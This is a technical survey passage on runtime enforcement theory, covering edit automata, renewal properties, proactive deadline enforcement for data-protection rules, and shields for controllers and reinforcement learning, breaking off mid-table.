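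Kim and colleagues define a monitorable property as a safety property for which an algorithm can eventually recognise every prefix that no continuation can repair. This is weaker than decidability, because the algorithm may run forever on a good prefix. If their example is reversed, so that the encoded program must not halt, a monitor can detect a violation by running the program until it halts, however long that takes. That may be enough for a monitor that only reports violations, but one that enforces the property has to answer before the action goes ahead, so it needs an algorithm that always finishes with a yes or a no. This is why enforcement requires decidability, a condition that comes from Viswanathan's thesis, *Foundations for the run-time analysis of software systems*.

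Hamlen and colleagues show that the policies satisfying this condition and Schneider's three are exactly the co-recursively enumerable ones. For such a policy, a systematic search can check every finite prefix of every execution a program could have, stopping at the first unacceptable one. If the program violates the policy, the search will find a violation in finite time, but if the program complies, the search may go on forever without confirming it.

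Conversely, the four conditions count a policy as enforceable if some search procedure eventually exposes every program that violates it. A monitor that can read the program's code can run this search alongside the program, advancing the search by one step for each event in the trace, and intervene when the search finds a violation, though this may be long after the harm is done. Viswanathan had proved that the MaC system could enforce every policy in this class. Hamlen and colleagues call proofs of this kind misleading, because the system cannot always signal a violation before it happens, as in the example of the lent resource.

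Most safety properties have no monitor, because there are far more safety properties than algorithms. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* reports that there are as many safety properties as real numbers. Algorithms could all be put in a numbered list, since each has a finite text. However, most safety properties also have no finite description, so nobody could specify them.

A check that always finishes but takes too long is a more practical concern. A monitor usually shares memory and processor time with its target, and if the target produces observations faster than the monitor can process them, the target has to wait. Kim and colleagues proved that checking a finite trace against a rule written in CCS, a standard notation for interacting processes, is NP-complete. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

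### Monitors with limited memory

A security automaton can have infinitely many states, but a real monitor has finite memory, so it cannot enforce a safety property that needs unlimited memory. In Schneider's example, a variable x must equal the sum of all its earlier values at every step. The monitor has to store the running total, which can grow without bound. He did not expect this to matter in practice, since the mechanisms that enforce real security policies use only modest amounts of storage.

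*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) examines how a monitor's enforcement power changes if it records less than the full trace. Fong's "shallow history automaton" records which events it has allowed, but not their order or how often each occurred. He set no limit on the monitor's computing power and considered only finite traces, so any loss of enforcement power comes from the missing information.

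His proof of the loss uses four events. The policy allows the sequences a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c, along with their prefixes, and nothing else. After a, b the next event must be c, and after b, a it must be d. A shallow-history monitor stores the same set {a, b} in both cases. To allow both valid sequences, it has to allow both c and d after storing that set, so it also allows a, b, d, c, which the policy forbids.

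A monitor under this restriction can still enforce the Chinese Wall policy, because whether someone may open a company's file depends only on which files they have already opened, not on the order in which they opened them. It can also enforce the tested-install rule, since it only has to check whether pass(v) is in the set.

A monitor that records only the set of past events cannot enforce the ten-step rule. Suppose the target keeps reinstalling version 2, which has passed its tests, while request(7) remains unanswered. The set is the same after the first reinstallation as after the ninth, so the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. Yet it has to allow the second reinstallation, because the answer may still come in time, and stop the tenth.

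Fong extended the result to any fixed restriction on what a monitor remembers. A monitor that can distinguish every pair of histories that another can, and some further pairs, can enforce strictly more policies. The weakest monitor in the resulting order has no memory and can only forbid certain events outright.

Some restrictions cannot be compared in this way. Java's stack inspection checks only which functions are currently running. It can enforce "no b while a is running" but not "no b if a has ever run", because it retains nothing about a function that has finished. A shallow-history monitor can enforce the second policy but not the first. It records that a has run, but if a has started and finished more than once, the record does not show whether a is running now.

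Deleting history can even help a monitor enforce a policy. Suppose a document may go back and forth between editing and review, and the next permitted step depends only on the last one. A monitor that keeps every past step in a set, which doesn't record their order, cannot determine which came last. If it deletes the old entry whenever it adds a new one, it can enforce the policy.

What a monitor has to remember also depends on what information each event contains. If every event includes its position in the sequence, a shallow-history monitor can work out the complete order from the set of past events, so it can enforce everything that a monitor with full memory can.

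## Edit automata: monitors that withhold and insert actions

A stopping monitor either releases an action at once or halts the target. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analysed monitors that can also insert actions and suppress some of the target's actions without halting it.

Ligatti and colleagues first assumed that every target eventually terminates. For such targets, an edit automaton can enforce any property that the empty trace satisfies and an algorithm can check, so the model could not be used to compare these monitors with safety and liveness. In 2005, they extended the model to targets that may run forever, and their longer 2009 paper established exactly which properties edit automata can enforce. These include everything that truncation automata can enforce, as well as some liveness properties and some that are neither safety nor liveness.

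### Suppressing and inserting

An edit automaton has a finite or countably infinite set of states Q, a starting state and a computable transition function

δ: Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {none})

where A is the set of actions. Suppose the automaton is in state q and the target attempts action a. The automaton has two possible moves:

- Insert: if δ(q, a) = (q′, b), the automaton outputs b and moves to state q′. It has not yet dealt with a, which it considers again in the new state.
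- Suppress: if δ(q, a) = (q′, none), the automaton discards a, outputs nothing and moves to state q′.

The automaton builds its other responses from insertion and suppression. To accept a, it inserts a copy of a and then suppresses the target's own attempt. To replace a with b, it inserts b and suppresses a. To halt the target, it suppresses every action from then on. It can also delay a by suppressing it, recording it in the automaton's state and inserting it later.

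Delay is what takes these monitors beyond safety. Take a cash machine that has to log every payout before and after it happens. A valid trace consists of complete transactions of the form log(n), dispense(n), log(n), one after another, and nothing else. If a customer withdraws 20, the monitor works as follows:

| Target attempts | Are the attempts so far valid? | Monitor's response | Visible trace |
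|---|---|---|---|
| log(20) | No | Suppress and record | Empty |
| dispense(20) | No | Suppress and record | Empty |
| log(20) | Yes | Insert all three actions, suppress the attempt | log(20), dispense(20), log(20) |

After each of the first two steps, the target continues as if the action had taken effect. If the target crashes before the third step, the machine will not have paid out or logged anything.

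A truncation automaton cannot enforce this policy. The trace log(20) is invalid on its own, so the automaton would have to stop every transaction at its first step. The policy isn't a safety property, because completing the transaction makes the trace valid. It isn't a liveness property either, because a trace that starts with dispense(20) stays invalid however it continues.

### Renewal properties

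A property P is a renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ,

σ ∈ P ⇔ ∀i ∃j ≥ i: σⱼ ∈ P

In words, an infinite trace is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid prefixes. The definition places no condition on finite traces.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any renewal property that the empty trace satisfies, if an algorithm can decide which finite traces are valid. As in the result for truncation automata, transparency here has its strictest meaning, which is that the automaton must output valid traces unchanged.

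The proof constructs a monitor whose state records the actions it has released and those it is withholding. When the target attempts an action, the monitor checks whether all the actions attempted so far, including the new one, form a valid trace. If so, it releases the withheld actions in order, followed by the new one. If not, it withholds the new action too.

At any moment, the visible trace is then the longest valid prefix of what the target has attempted. Such a prefix always exists because the empty trace is valid. The visible trace is therefore valid whenever the target stops, and it includes everything the target attempted if that whole trace was valid.

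Suppose instead that the target runs forever. If its trace is valid, valid prefixes keep occurring, so the monitor eventually releases every action. If its trace is invalid, only finitely many prefixes are valid, so the monitor releases the longest of them and then nothing more. The left-to-right half of the definition therefore gives transparency, and the right-to-left half gives soundness.

The renewal condition is also almost necessary. Suppose an edit automaton enforces P, and let σ be an infinite trace. The target might stop after any prefix, so whenever a prefix is valid, the automaton must have released exactly that prefix. If σ has infinitely many valid prefixes, the automaton releases all of σ, so σ is valid by soundness.

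Suppose σ is valid but has only finitely many valid prefixes. Transparency requires the automaton to release all of σ. To go beyond the last valid prefix, it must output the whole infinite remainder of σ in response to a single attempted action. If it released only a few more actions and then waited for the target, the target might stop and leave an invalid trace. Outputting the remainder is transparent only if σ is the one valid continuation of what the target has attempted.

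Ligatti and colleagues call this exception the corner case. For example, suppose the only valid traces are the empty one and the one that repeats action a forever. The infinite trace's only valid prefix is the empty one, but the monitor can take over as soon as the target attempts its first a and output a forever.

The exact theorem in the 2009 paper keeps the conditions on the empty trace and decidability. It also requires every infinite trace either to satisfy the renewal condition or to be a corner case in which an algorithm can compute the remaining actions. This exception has little practical value, because when the policy determines the rest of the run, there is no further need for the target.

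### Which requirements are renewal properties

Every safety property is a renewal property. If an infinite trace satisfies a safety property, so do all its prefixes, and if it violates the property, every prefix beyond some point is invalid. Liveness properties fall on both sides of the boundary:

| Requirement | Kind | Renewal? | Infinite traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any safety property | Safety | Yes | A violation leaves only finitely many valid prefixes |
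| The cash machine makes only complete transactions | Neither | Yes | Every completed transaction gives a valid prefix |
| The target eventually performs an audit | Liveness | Yes | Every prefix is valid from the audit onwards, and none before |
| The target terminates | Liveness | No | The trace is invalid, but all its prefixes are valid |
| The target never terminates | Liveness | No | The trace is valid, but none of its prefixes are |
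| The target eventually releases every resource it acquires | Liveness | No | A valid trace may always have some resource in use |

The job-done rule has the same form as the audit requirement. It is a renewal property, but a target that does nothing violates it, and an edit automaton cannot correct this because it can act only when the target attempts something. The owner would have to exempt idle targets, so that the rule becomes "if the target does anything, it eventually completes the job".

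Resource availability fails because periods of use can overlap. The every-request-served rule fails for the same reason, as this trace shows:

request(1), request(2), serve(1), request(3), serve(2), request(4), serve(3), …

The target serves each request soon after it arrives, so the trace is valid. But from the first action on, at least one request is always waiting, so the only valid prefix is the empty one. The monitor from the proof would withhold every action forever. No other edit automaton could do better under strict transparency, because the target always has many valid continuations, so the corner case doesn't apply.

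The difficulty disappears if requests come one at a time. Suppose the rule requires that the target serve every request and that no request arrive while another is waiting. A valid infinite trace then has infinitely many points at which no request is waiting, and the prefix ending at each of them is valid. In an invalid infinite trace, either some request waits forever or two requests overlap, and every prefix is invalid once that request arrives or the overlap begins. The combined rule is therefore a renewal property.

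The exact wording of a rule matters too. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) analyses the rule "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement" using requests without numbers. One acknowledgement then clears every waiting request, so a valid prefix ends at each acknowledgement, however much the requests overlap. The rule is therefore a renewal property, although in English it sounds almost the same as the every-request-served rule.

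An owner could make the numbered version a renewal property by accepting more finite traces, but some of those traces would leave requests unanswered, which the owner wanted to prevent. Suppose the monitor releases actions only at checkpoints, and a new checkpoint occurs as soon as the target has served every request that was waiting at the previous one. An infinite trace then has infinitely many checkpoints exactly when the target serves every request, so the new rule is a renewal property if the owner counts the prefixes that end at checkpoints as the valid finite traces. However, requests can still be waiting at a checkpoint. If the target never serves request 7, the visible trace may end with that request unanswered.

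### Verifying a property and enforcing it

Falcone and colleagues use an older classification of properties, called the safety-progress classification. It has four basic classes, each defined by how many prefixes of an infinite trace must belong to some chosen set of finite traces:

- Safety: all prefixes. The tested-install rule is an example.
- Guarantee: at least one prefix. The job-done rule is an example.
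- Response: infinitely many prefixes. The rule about requests and acknowledgements is an example.
- Persistence: all but finitely many prefixes. An example is "from some time on, the target installs nothing more".

The response properties include all safety and guarantee properties, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* notes that they are the same as the renewal properties. Falcone and colleagues proved, without assuming any particular kind of automaton, that the enforceable properties are exactly the response properties. They count a property as enforceable if every invalid infinite trace has a longest valid prefix, which a monitor could release.

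Persistence properties outside the response class fail this test. One example is the requirement that from some point on the target performs only action a. If the target alternates a and b forever, the trace is invalid, but every prefix that ends in a is valid, so there is no longest valid prefix. To enforce the requirement, a monitor would have to determine at some point that the target would never perform b again.

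The same paper compares enforcement with verification, in which a monitor only reports a verdict. By the classical definition, a property is verifiable if every prefix has some continuation after which the verdict is certain. The rule about requests and acknowledgements is not verifiable, as Amjad and colleagues also concluded, but a monitor that withholds actions can enforce it.

A property can also be verifiable but not enforceable. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* gives the example of a server that must, after a first success, reach a point from which it grants every request. The property is verifiable because any prefix can still lead to a definite violation. It isn't enforceable because a server that forever alternates between denying and granting requests violates the property while producing infinitely many valid prefixes.

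Falcone and colleagues also show how to derive both sorts of monitor from one automaton. Each of its states carries one of four verdicts: true for good, true for now, false for now, or false for good. A verification monitor reports the verdict. An enforcement monitor instead performs the matching operation:

- True for good: release everything and switch the monitor off.
- True for now: release the withheld actions and the new one.
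- False for now: store the new action.
- False for good: halt the target.

For example, if the target must alternate requests and grants, the monitor stores each request, releases it together with the grant, and halts the target if a second request comes before the grant. Flips in a provisional verdict are useful to an enforcement monitor because they mark when it can safely release stored actions, although Amjad and colleagues criticised provisional verdicts because a healthy system can make them flip endlessly.

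### Hiding unfinished work

By the theorem, monitors can enforce some liveness properties, but the monitor in the proof doesn't make anything good happen. Under the job-done rule, with idle targets exempt, every non-empty trace without done is invalid, so the monitor withholds each of the target's actions, including every answer to a user, until the migration is complete. If that takes three weeks, the monitor then releases three weeks of actions at once. If the target never finishes, the visible trace stays empty and satisfies the rule only because of the exemption.

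This monitor can't solve the problem by inserting an action either. Strict transparency requires it to output every valid trace unchanged, and until done arrives, the trace may still become valid in many different ways. If the monitor inserted done and the target then completed the job, the output would contain an extra action. Because every prefix can still be extended to satisfy a liveness property, the monitor can never determine that the target has failed and start repairing the trace.

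The monitor provides something closer to a guarantee that work becomes visible only when it is complete. For some purposes, that is what an owner needs. If the monitor in Schneider's seller example withholds the payment until the service arrives, a customer whose order never comes pays nothing. The same approach suits the cash machine, because a missing payout is much less serious than an unrecorded one.

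Withholding actions helps much less when people are waiting for a service to respond. If the target never serves request 7, withholding the request makes the visible trace valid, but the user still has no answer. The formal property holds because it applies to the monitor's output, which doesn't include the request.

### When a monitor can hold an action back

The construction treats every action as one that the monitor can suppress now and perform later. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* separates these two abilities and sorts actions into four groups:

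| | Monitor can insert it | Monitor cannot insert it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor can suppress it | Controllable | Suppressible |
| Monitor cannot suppress it | Insertable | Observable |

"Controllable" has a narrower meaning here than in the work of Basin and colleagues, where an action is controllable if the monitor can prevent it. A delay before processing a request is insertable, because the monitor can add a delay but cannot remove one that the target has already caused. Receiving user input is suppressible, because a monitor can block the input but cannot create it.

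A monitor that withholds an action and releases it later must be able to both suppress and insert that action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* therefore requires every action that leaves the trace temporarily invalid to be controllable. Ligatti and colleagues listed bounded availability, a time-limited version of the rule that acquired resources must be released, as an enforceable policy. With partial control, it is enforceable only if every action between acquiring a resource and releasing it is controllable.

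Ligatti and colleagues recognised this limit. A monitor cannot withhold an email until it sees what the target does with the reply, because no reply comes until the email has been sent. Many tool calls by AI agents are irreversible in the same way. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action because it lacks something the action requires, such as a secret key.

In the running example, request(n) records that a user's request has arrived. A monitor can keep the request from the target, but the user has still sent it. If the monitor can only observe arrivals, the visible trace is invalid as soon as request(7) appears, and the monitor cannot enforce the rule that every request is served, even when requests come one at a time. In the seller example, by contrast, the monitor can withhold the payment if it sits between the program and the bank.

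Releasing the withheld actions is another weak point. An edit automaton outputs at most one action per move, so the monitor releases log(20), dispense(20) and log(20) one after another, and the visible trace is invalid until the last action is released. Soundness applies only to the completed output, and the model doesn't include failed actions. In a real machine, the notes might jam after the first log entry. Withholding protects the trace if the target stops halfway, but not if the equipment fails while carrying out the released actions.

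The monitor also has to store the actions it withholds, with no limit on how long it may have to wait. A monitor with finite storage would eventually have to discard actions or stop the target, even if the next action would have made the trace valid.

### Actions that return results

Programs usually need the results of their actions. For example, a program might read a line of input and then print it. If the monitor withholds the read, the program waits for the line and attempts nothing further, while the monitor waits for the program's next action to decide whether to release the read. Edit automata cannot represent this deadlock, because their actions have no results and the target's next action always arrives.

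Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, replaced edit automata with mandatory results automata. These monitors must return a result for each action before the target continues, and they can transform results as well as actions. For example, a monitor could let a program read a directory but remove confidential file names from the list the program receives. The model also distinguishes the actions the target requests from those the underlying system carries out.

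The new requirement limits withholding but still allows some of it. Reddy (2009) showed in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* that monitors that must return results can enforce strictly more than the safety policies, including some nontrivial liveness policies. Some actions, such as writing a log entry, may return nothing that the target uses, so the monitor can let the target continue and write the entry later. The dispense action is harder to withhold because, if the target needs to know whether the notes came out, the monitor would have to report success before trying to dispense them. Dolzhenko, Ligatti and Reddy (2015) later gave the model a journal-length treatment in *Modeling runtime enforcement with mandatory results automata*.

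### Looser definitions of equivalence

For a service with many users, strict transparency can be stricter than the owner needs. Suppose the owner doesn't mind the order of actions that concern different requests, as long as each request comes before its own answer. A monitor could then withhold request(n) until the target attempts serve(n) and release the two together. The overlapping trace would come out as

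request(1), serve(1), request(2), serve(2), request(3), serve(3), …

This output is valid and equivalent to the original, so the monitor no longer has to wait for a moment when no requests are pending. If the target never serves request 7, the monitor withholds only that request and releases the others. An edit automaton that can withhold arrivals can therefore enforce the every-request-served rule under this definition of equivalence, although it hides request 7 instead of getting it answered.

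A definition of enforcement can also be so loose that it is meaningless. Suppose an owner cares about only one property and treats all traces that satisfy it as equivalent. If the empty trace satisfies the property, a monitor that suppresses every action is sound. It is also transparent, because its empty output is equivalent to every trace that satisfies the property. The 2009 paper uses this kind of equivalence to show that every reasonable property becomes enforceable, where the empty trace must satisfy a property for it to count as reasonable.

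*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* reaches the same result for monitors that can only delete actions. If a trace counts as equivalent to whatever remains after the deletions, such a monitor can enforce every reasonable property by outputting nothing. Calling a property enforceable therefore means little without specifying which changes to a valid trace are acceptable.

### Correcting invalid traces

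The definition of enforcement specifies even less about invalid traces. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, discovered this when they tried, as an exercise, to derive a published example of an edit automaton from the theorem in the paper that contains the example. That theorem covers finite traces, and its proof uses the same technique of withholding actions until they form a valid trace.

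The example is a market in which anyone who takes n apples must pay for n apples, before or after taking them. The published automaton issues a warning if a customer takes apples and does not pay immediately. Bielova and Massacci compared its output with that of the automaton from the proof, and with what they would have expected from the policy's description in English:

| Customer attempts | Expected output | Published automaton | Automaton from the proof |
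|---|---|---|---|
| pay(1), take(1) | pay(1), take(1) | take(1), pay(1) | pay(1), take(1) |
| take(1), pay(2), take(2) | pay(2), take(2) | warn | Nothing |
| take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2) | warn, browse, pay(2), take(2) | warn, take(2), pay(2) | Nothing |

The automata agree on the valid trace in the first row, since the policy treats the two orders as equivalent, but they behave quite differently on the invalid traces. The automaton from the proof only delays the customer's actions, so one unpaid apple blocks every later purchase, even if the customer pays for it. The published automaton corrects some of the customer's behaviour, but not in the way the English description suggests.

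Soundness and transparency do not determine which behaviour is right, because after the longest valid prefix they require only that the output be valid. Proving that a monitor enforces a policy therefore proves very little about how it responds to a violation, even though that response is often the reason for having the monitor. Bielova and Massacci also point out that the market policy was stated only in English, with no formal definition of which traces were valid, so it was hard to assess the claim that the published automaton enforced it.

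The tested-install rule has the same problem. For a safety property, the monitor from the proof never withholds an action and releases it later, because an invalid trace can never become valid again. If the target attempts one untested install, the monitor suppresses that install and everything after it, as if it had halted the target. Most owners would much prefer a monitor that drops only the untested install, but it is no better under the definition.

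Later work has tried to limit how monitors may change invalid traces. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* cites alternative definitions of enforcement by Khoury and Tawbi and by Bielova and colleagues, and argues for a stricter standard. It suggests that a practical monitor that suppresses actions should remove only those that violate the policy and preserve any valid behaviour in the rest of the trace.

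This standard is easy to apply to an untested install, but the set of valid traces doesn't always determine which action is at fault. If a customer takes an apple and then browses, the monitor could remove the take action, or remove the browse action and wait for payment. Bielova and Massacci found similar gaps in the market policy, whose description doesn't make clear, for example, whether a customer who has paid for one apple may start a second purchase before taking the first. A designer has to specify the preferred repair separately.

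Sometimes the best repair is to add an action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* gives the example of a policy that allows writing only to files that are already open. When the target tries to write to a closed file, a monitor can insert the missing open action first. All the target's own actions then remain in the trace, and the monitor does not have to store a long series of withheld actions. For the tested-install rule, a monitor could similarly run the missing tests before the install, but it can only start them. It cannot insert pass(v) unless version v passes, because otherwise the trace would satisfy the rule while untested code went into use.

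## Monitors that act to meet deadlines and obligations

If the target ignores request(7), an edit automaton cannot answer it, because the automaton acts only when the target attempts an action. A monitor with its own clock and its own way of answering requests does not have this limit. The owner could add a fallback server, a simple program that answers requests slowly but reliably, and let the monitor start it at any time. The monitor may then be able to enforce the ten-second rule, which a stopping monitor cannot enforce. Whether it succeeds depends on how fast the server works and how many requests arrive.

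### Enforcement as a game

Researchers analyse such monitors as players in a game against everything they do not control, including the users, the clock and the target. The target need not be hostile, but a monitor without a model of the target's code must allow for anything the target might do.

In the version of the game that Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) use in *Shield Synthesis*, the opponent starts each round by choosing an input. The monitor responds with an output, and the input and output together determine the next state. A strategy specifies an output for every state and input, and it is winning if the requirement holds whatever inputs the opponent chooses. The winning region is the set of states from which the monitor has a winning strategy. The monitor can guarantee a requirement exactly when the game starts in that region.

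For a safety property, the monitor wins if play stays forever in a set F of safe states. An algorithm can find the winning region by elimination, starting with W₀ = F and computing

Wₖ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wₖ : ∀x ∃y: δ(g, x, y) ∈ Wₖ}

where x is an input, y is an output and δ(g, x, y) is the next state. Each pass removes the states from which the opponent can force play out of Wₖ in one round. If there are finitely many states, the removals eventually stop, and the states that remain are the winning region. The monitor wins by always choosing an output that keeps play inside it.

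For a goal, the algorithm starts with the set of states where the goal is achieved and repeatedly adds states from which the monitor can force play into that set. Clocks make such games much harder to solve. According to *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025), deciding whether a player can force a goal in a timed game is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Some tools still use games for timed rules, including *GREP*, by Renard, Rollet and Falcone (2017), which immediately releases any event the monitor cannot control.

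### A fallback server for the ten-second rule

Suppose the fallback server handles one request at a time, takes three seconds for each and never fails. In the worst case the target answers nobody, so the monitor has to start the fallback server early enough to answer every waiting request. If several requests arrive together at second 0 and no more follow until the server has answered them, the latest starting times are:

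| Requests | Time the fallback server needs | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 seconds | Second 7 |
| 2 | 6 seconds | Second 4 |
| 3 | 9 seconds | Second 1 |
| 4 | 12 seconds | None |

No strategy can guarantee answers to four simultaneous requests. The target may well answer some of them in time, but the monitor cannot rely on that.

When requests arrive at different times, the fallback server should take them in order of deadline. Let the deadlines be d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ dₙ. Starting at time t, the server can meet all of them exactly when

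t + 3k ≤ dₖ for every k from 1 to n

Suppose one request arrives at second 0 and two more at second 5. Their deadlines are seconds 10, 15 and 15, so the inequalities require a start by seconds 7, 9 and 6 respectively. The monitor must therefore take over by second 6, although it could have waited until second 7 if the oldest request were the only one.

The monitor also has to allow for requests that have not arrived yet. Suppose one request is waiting from second 0 and three more arrive at second 6. The fallback server then has twelve seconds of work to finish by second 16, so it must start by second 4, two seconds before the other three requests arrive. If the monitor waits until second 7, the server cannot finish in time.

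The guarantee therefore needs a limit on how quickly requests arrive. If requests always come at least three seconds apart, the monitor can safely wait until each is seven seconds old, however long the service runs, because the fallback server finishes each answer before it has to start the next. But if users may send four requests at once, the game starts outside the winning region. The owner could let the monitor refuse the fourth request, but the monitor would then enforce a weaker rule, that each *accepted* request gets an answer within ten seconds.

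Before taking over, the monitor also has to determine whether the target has already acted. In *LoopSkill* (2026), a study of coding agents, three failures happened because a safeguard prevented the system from sending a message twice and the system could not confirm in time that the first had gone through.

### Causing actions before a deadline

Data-protection law contains obligations with the same form as the ten-second rule. For example, the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can be formalised as

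□ ∀c, d, u: deletion_request(c, d, u) → ♢[0,30] delete(c, d, u)

Here □ means "at all times" and ♢[0,30] means "at some time in the next 30 days". Under the rule, if user u requests deletion of data item d in category c, the system must delete it within 30 days.

Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2022), in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, studied monitors that can cause and suppress actions in real time. That work covered only monitors that respond to the target's actions. Missing a deadline involves no action by the target, so later work added proactive enforcement, in which the monitor can also act without any prompt from the target. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, describe a tool called WhyEnf that can intervene on three occasions:

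- Before an action that it can suppress, it may block the action, cause others, or both.
- After an action that it can only observe, it may cause a corrective action.
- Before each clock tick, it may cause actions even if the target has done nothing.

Suppose a user requests a deletion on day 10 and the system does nothing. WhyEnf records an obligation to delete the item within 30 days. The remaining time falls to 29 days on day 11 and to one day on day 39. On day 40, just before the clock moves on, WhyEnf commands the deletion. If the system had deleted the item earlier, the obligation would have lapsed.

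In this model, a caused action takes effect at once, so WhyEnf can wait until the last tick. But the interval between ticks has to be longer than s + 2c + e, where s is the longest time the target needs to report its actions and carry out commands, c is the longest communication delay, and e is the longest time the monitor takes to decide. The fallback server needs three seconds on top of this, so it may start while the target is still working on an answer that would have come at second 9. If the monitor can then discard the fallback answer, the visible trace stays the same. But some actions, such as migrating a database, are harder to discard halfway through.

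### Which obligations a monitor can enforce

WhyEnf checks in advance whether it can enforce a formula, using rules that follow the formula's structure. The owner declares which actions are causable and which are suppressable. A negation swaps the two, since causing "not A" means suppressing A. To cause "A and B", the monitor must be able to cause both, but it can suppress "A and B" by suppressing either. It can cause "if A, then B" by causing B or by suppressing A. The monitor can enforce the erasure rule if *delete* is causable.

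Under these rules, a monitor can enforce an obligation only if it can perform the required action itself or make the system perform it. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2020) applies the same idea to industrial controllers that an attacker may have taken over. Its monitors suppress incorrect actions and, if the controller fails to issue a correct one, issue it themselves.

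Data minimisation, one of the data-protection rules that Hublet and colleagues tested, requires the system eventually to use all the data it collects. The monitor can block the use of data but cannot make the system use it, so it could enforce the rule only by preventing all collection.

Another rule requires the system to delete collected data eventually but sets no deadline. The monitor can cause deletion, but if it may always wait another day, it could wait forever. WhyEnf therefore needs a finite limit, such as 90 days. Enforcing this limit guarantees the original rule, but the monitor will also interfere with a system that would have complied by deleting the data on day 91.

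Hublet and colleagues proved that, in their model, a monitor can transparently enforce only safety properties. To see why, take a trace σ and suppose that every prefix of σ has some continuation that satisfies the property. Transparency requires the monitor to leave each prefix unchanged, because the target might still go on to satisfy the property. The monitor therefore never changes σ, and by soundness σ must satisfy the property. So every violating trace has a prefix with no continuation that satisfies the property, which is the definition of safety.

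Edit automata avoid this limit by withholding actions, but WhyEnf has to decide about each action immediately. Its advantage is that it gets the data deleted, whereas an edit automaton hides the fact that nobody has deleted it.

A monitor that causes actions, unlike one that only blocks them, may also never finish responding to an event. Under the rule "whenever A(x) happens, A(x + 1) happens too", a single event would make the monitor cause an endless series of others. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025) exclude such rules in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, which describes a faster tool called EnfGuard.

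Performance tests of WhyEnf and EnfGuard replayed logs at increasing speeds. WhyEnf could enforce six of the seven data-protection rules on a log of 5,630 events from a real system. It kept up on all six at an average of 51 events per second, with a maximum delay of 96 milliseconds. EnfGuard supports all 39 rules in a larger set of benchmarks and enforced 38 of them in real time, while WhyEnf supports 17. EnfGuard processed between 1,000 and 14,000 events per second for simpler rules, but only 20 to 200 for many rules that involved frequent statistical calculations or interventions.

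These speeds are adequate for many business systems, but replaying a log measures only how quickly the monitor issues a command, not whether a live system would carry it out. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (2025), Hublet, Basin and colleagues point out that developers must also ensure that the system's actions report the right events. If a deletion command removes a record but leaves a backup copy, the trace can contain *delete* even though the data still exists.

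### Shields

A shield is a monitor that an algorithm computes from a model of the system. If the target chooses an action after which the shield could no longer guarantee the requirement, the shield replaces that action. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for hardware circuits, which must produce an output at every step, so a shield for such a circuit cannot halt it or withhold an output until more information arrives. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) contrasts shields with general edit automata on this point.

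Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. It has to obey three safety rules:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both roads have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment when both have red.

The controller may be too complicated to verify, but the shield can be built from these rules alone. If the controller shows green to both roads, the shield changes at least one light to red. The shield should change the output only when necessary, and as little as possible, because the controller may have other useful features that the three rules don't cover.

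After a correction, the shield has to infer which output was intended. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The intended output may have been to keep the farm road green or to turn both lights red, so the shield tracks both possibilities. If the controller next gives green to the highway alone, the shield infers that both lights should have been red, since otherwise the new output would be a second error.

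In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The shield does not depend on how the learning algorithm works. In all their test scenarios, shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback is that somebody has to provide an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

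### Why a safety shield allows a system to stand still

Like Ammann's kernel, the traffic-light shield never corrects a controller that shows red to both roads forever. The same happens whenever doing nothing is safe, because no prefix of the idle trace violates the safety property, and a shield that interferes only when necessary must leave that trace unchanged.

Designers usually rely on the target to make progress. In a demonstration from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program has to cross a slippery grid to a goal without falling into lava. The shield enforces only the requirement to avoid the lava, and the program has to learn from its rewards to reach the goal. If it learned to stay in a safe corner instead, the shield would not intervene.

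A safety shield may also allow an action that makes the goal impossible. Suppose the target deletes the old database before copying the user records to the new one. This doesn't break the tested-install rule, but the target can never complete the migration job. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that interventions themselves can make a task permanently infeasible, and states that they must not.

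*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Its requirements include safety rules and goals that the system must achieve infinitely often. The shield keeps the system in the winning region of the combined game, so the goals always remain achievable. In the running example, such a shield would prevent the target from deleting the only copy of the records, but it would not make the target start copying them. The paper states that the shield does not enforce the goals, and a target could stay in the winning region forever without achieving any of them.

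### Shields that enforce liveness

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that pushes the target towards its goals. It handles all ω-regular properties, which are those that a finite automaton reading infinite traces can recognise. They include "the target performs an audit infinitely often" and "from some time on, the target installs nothing more".

The algorithm first solves a game on a graph of the system's states and actions. The result is a strategy template, which places three kinds of restriction on the target:

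- It must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a "co-live" action only finitely many times.
- If it keeps returning to the states where a "live group" of actions is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

The target is a policy that assigns a probability μ(a) to each action a available in the current state. At each step, the shield adjusts these probabilities:

| Kind of action | Adjusted weight |
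|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 |
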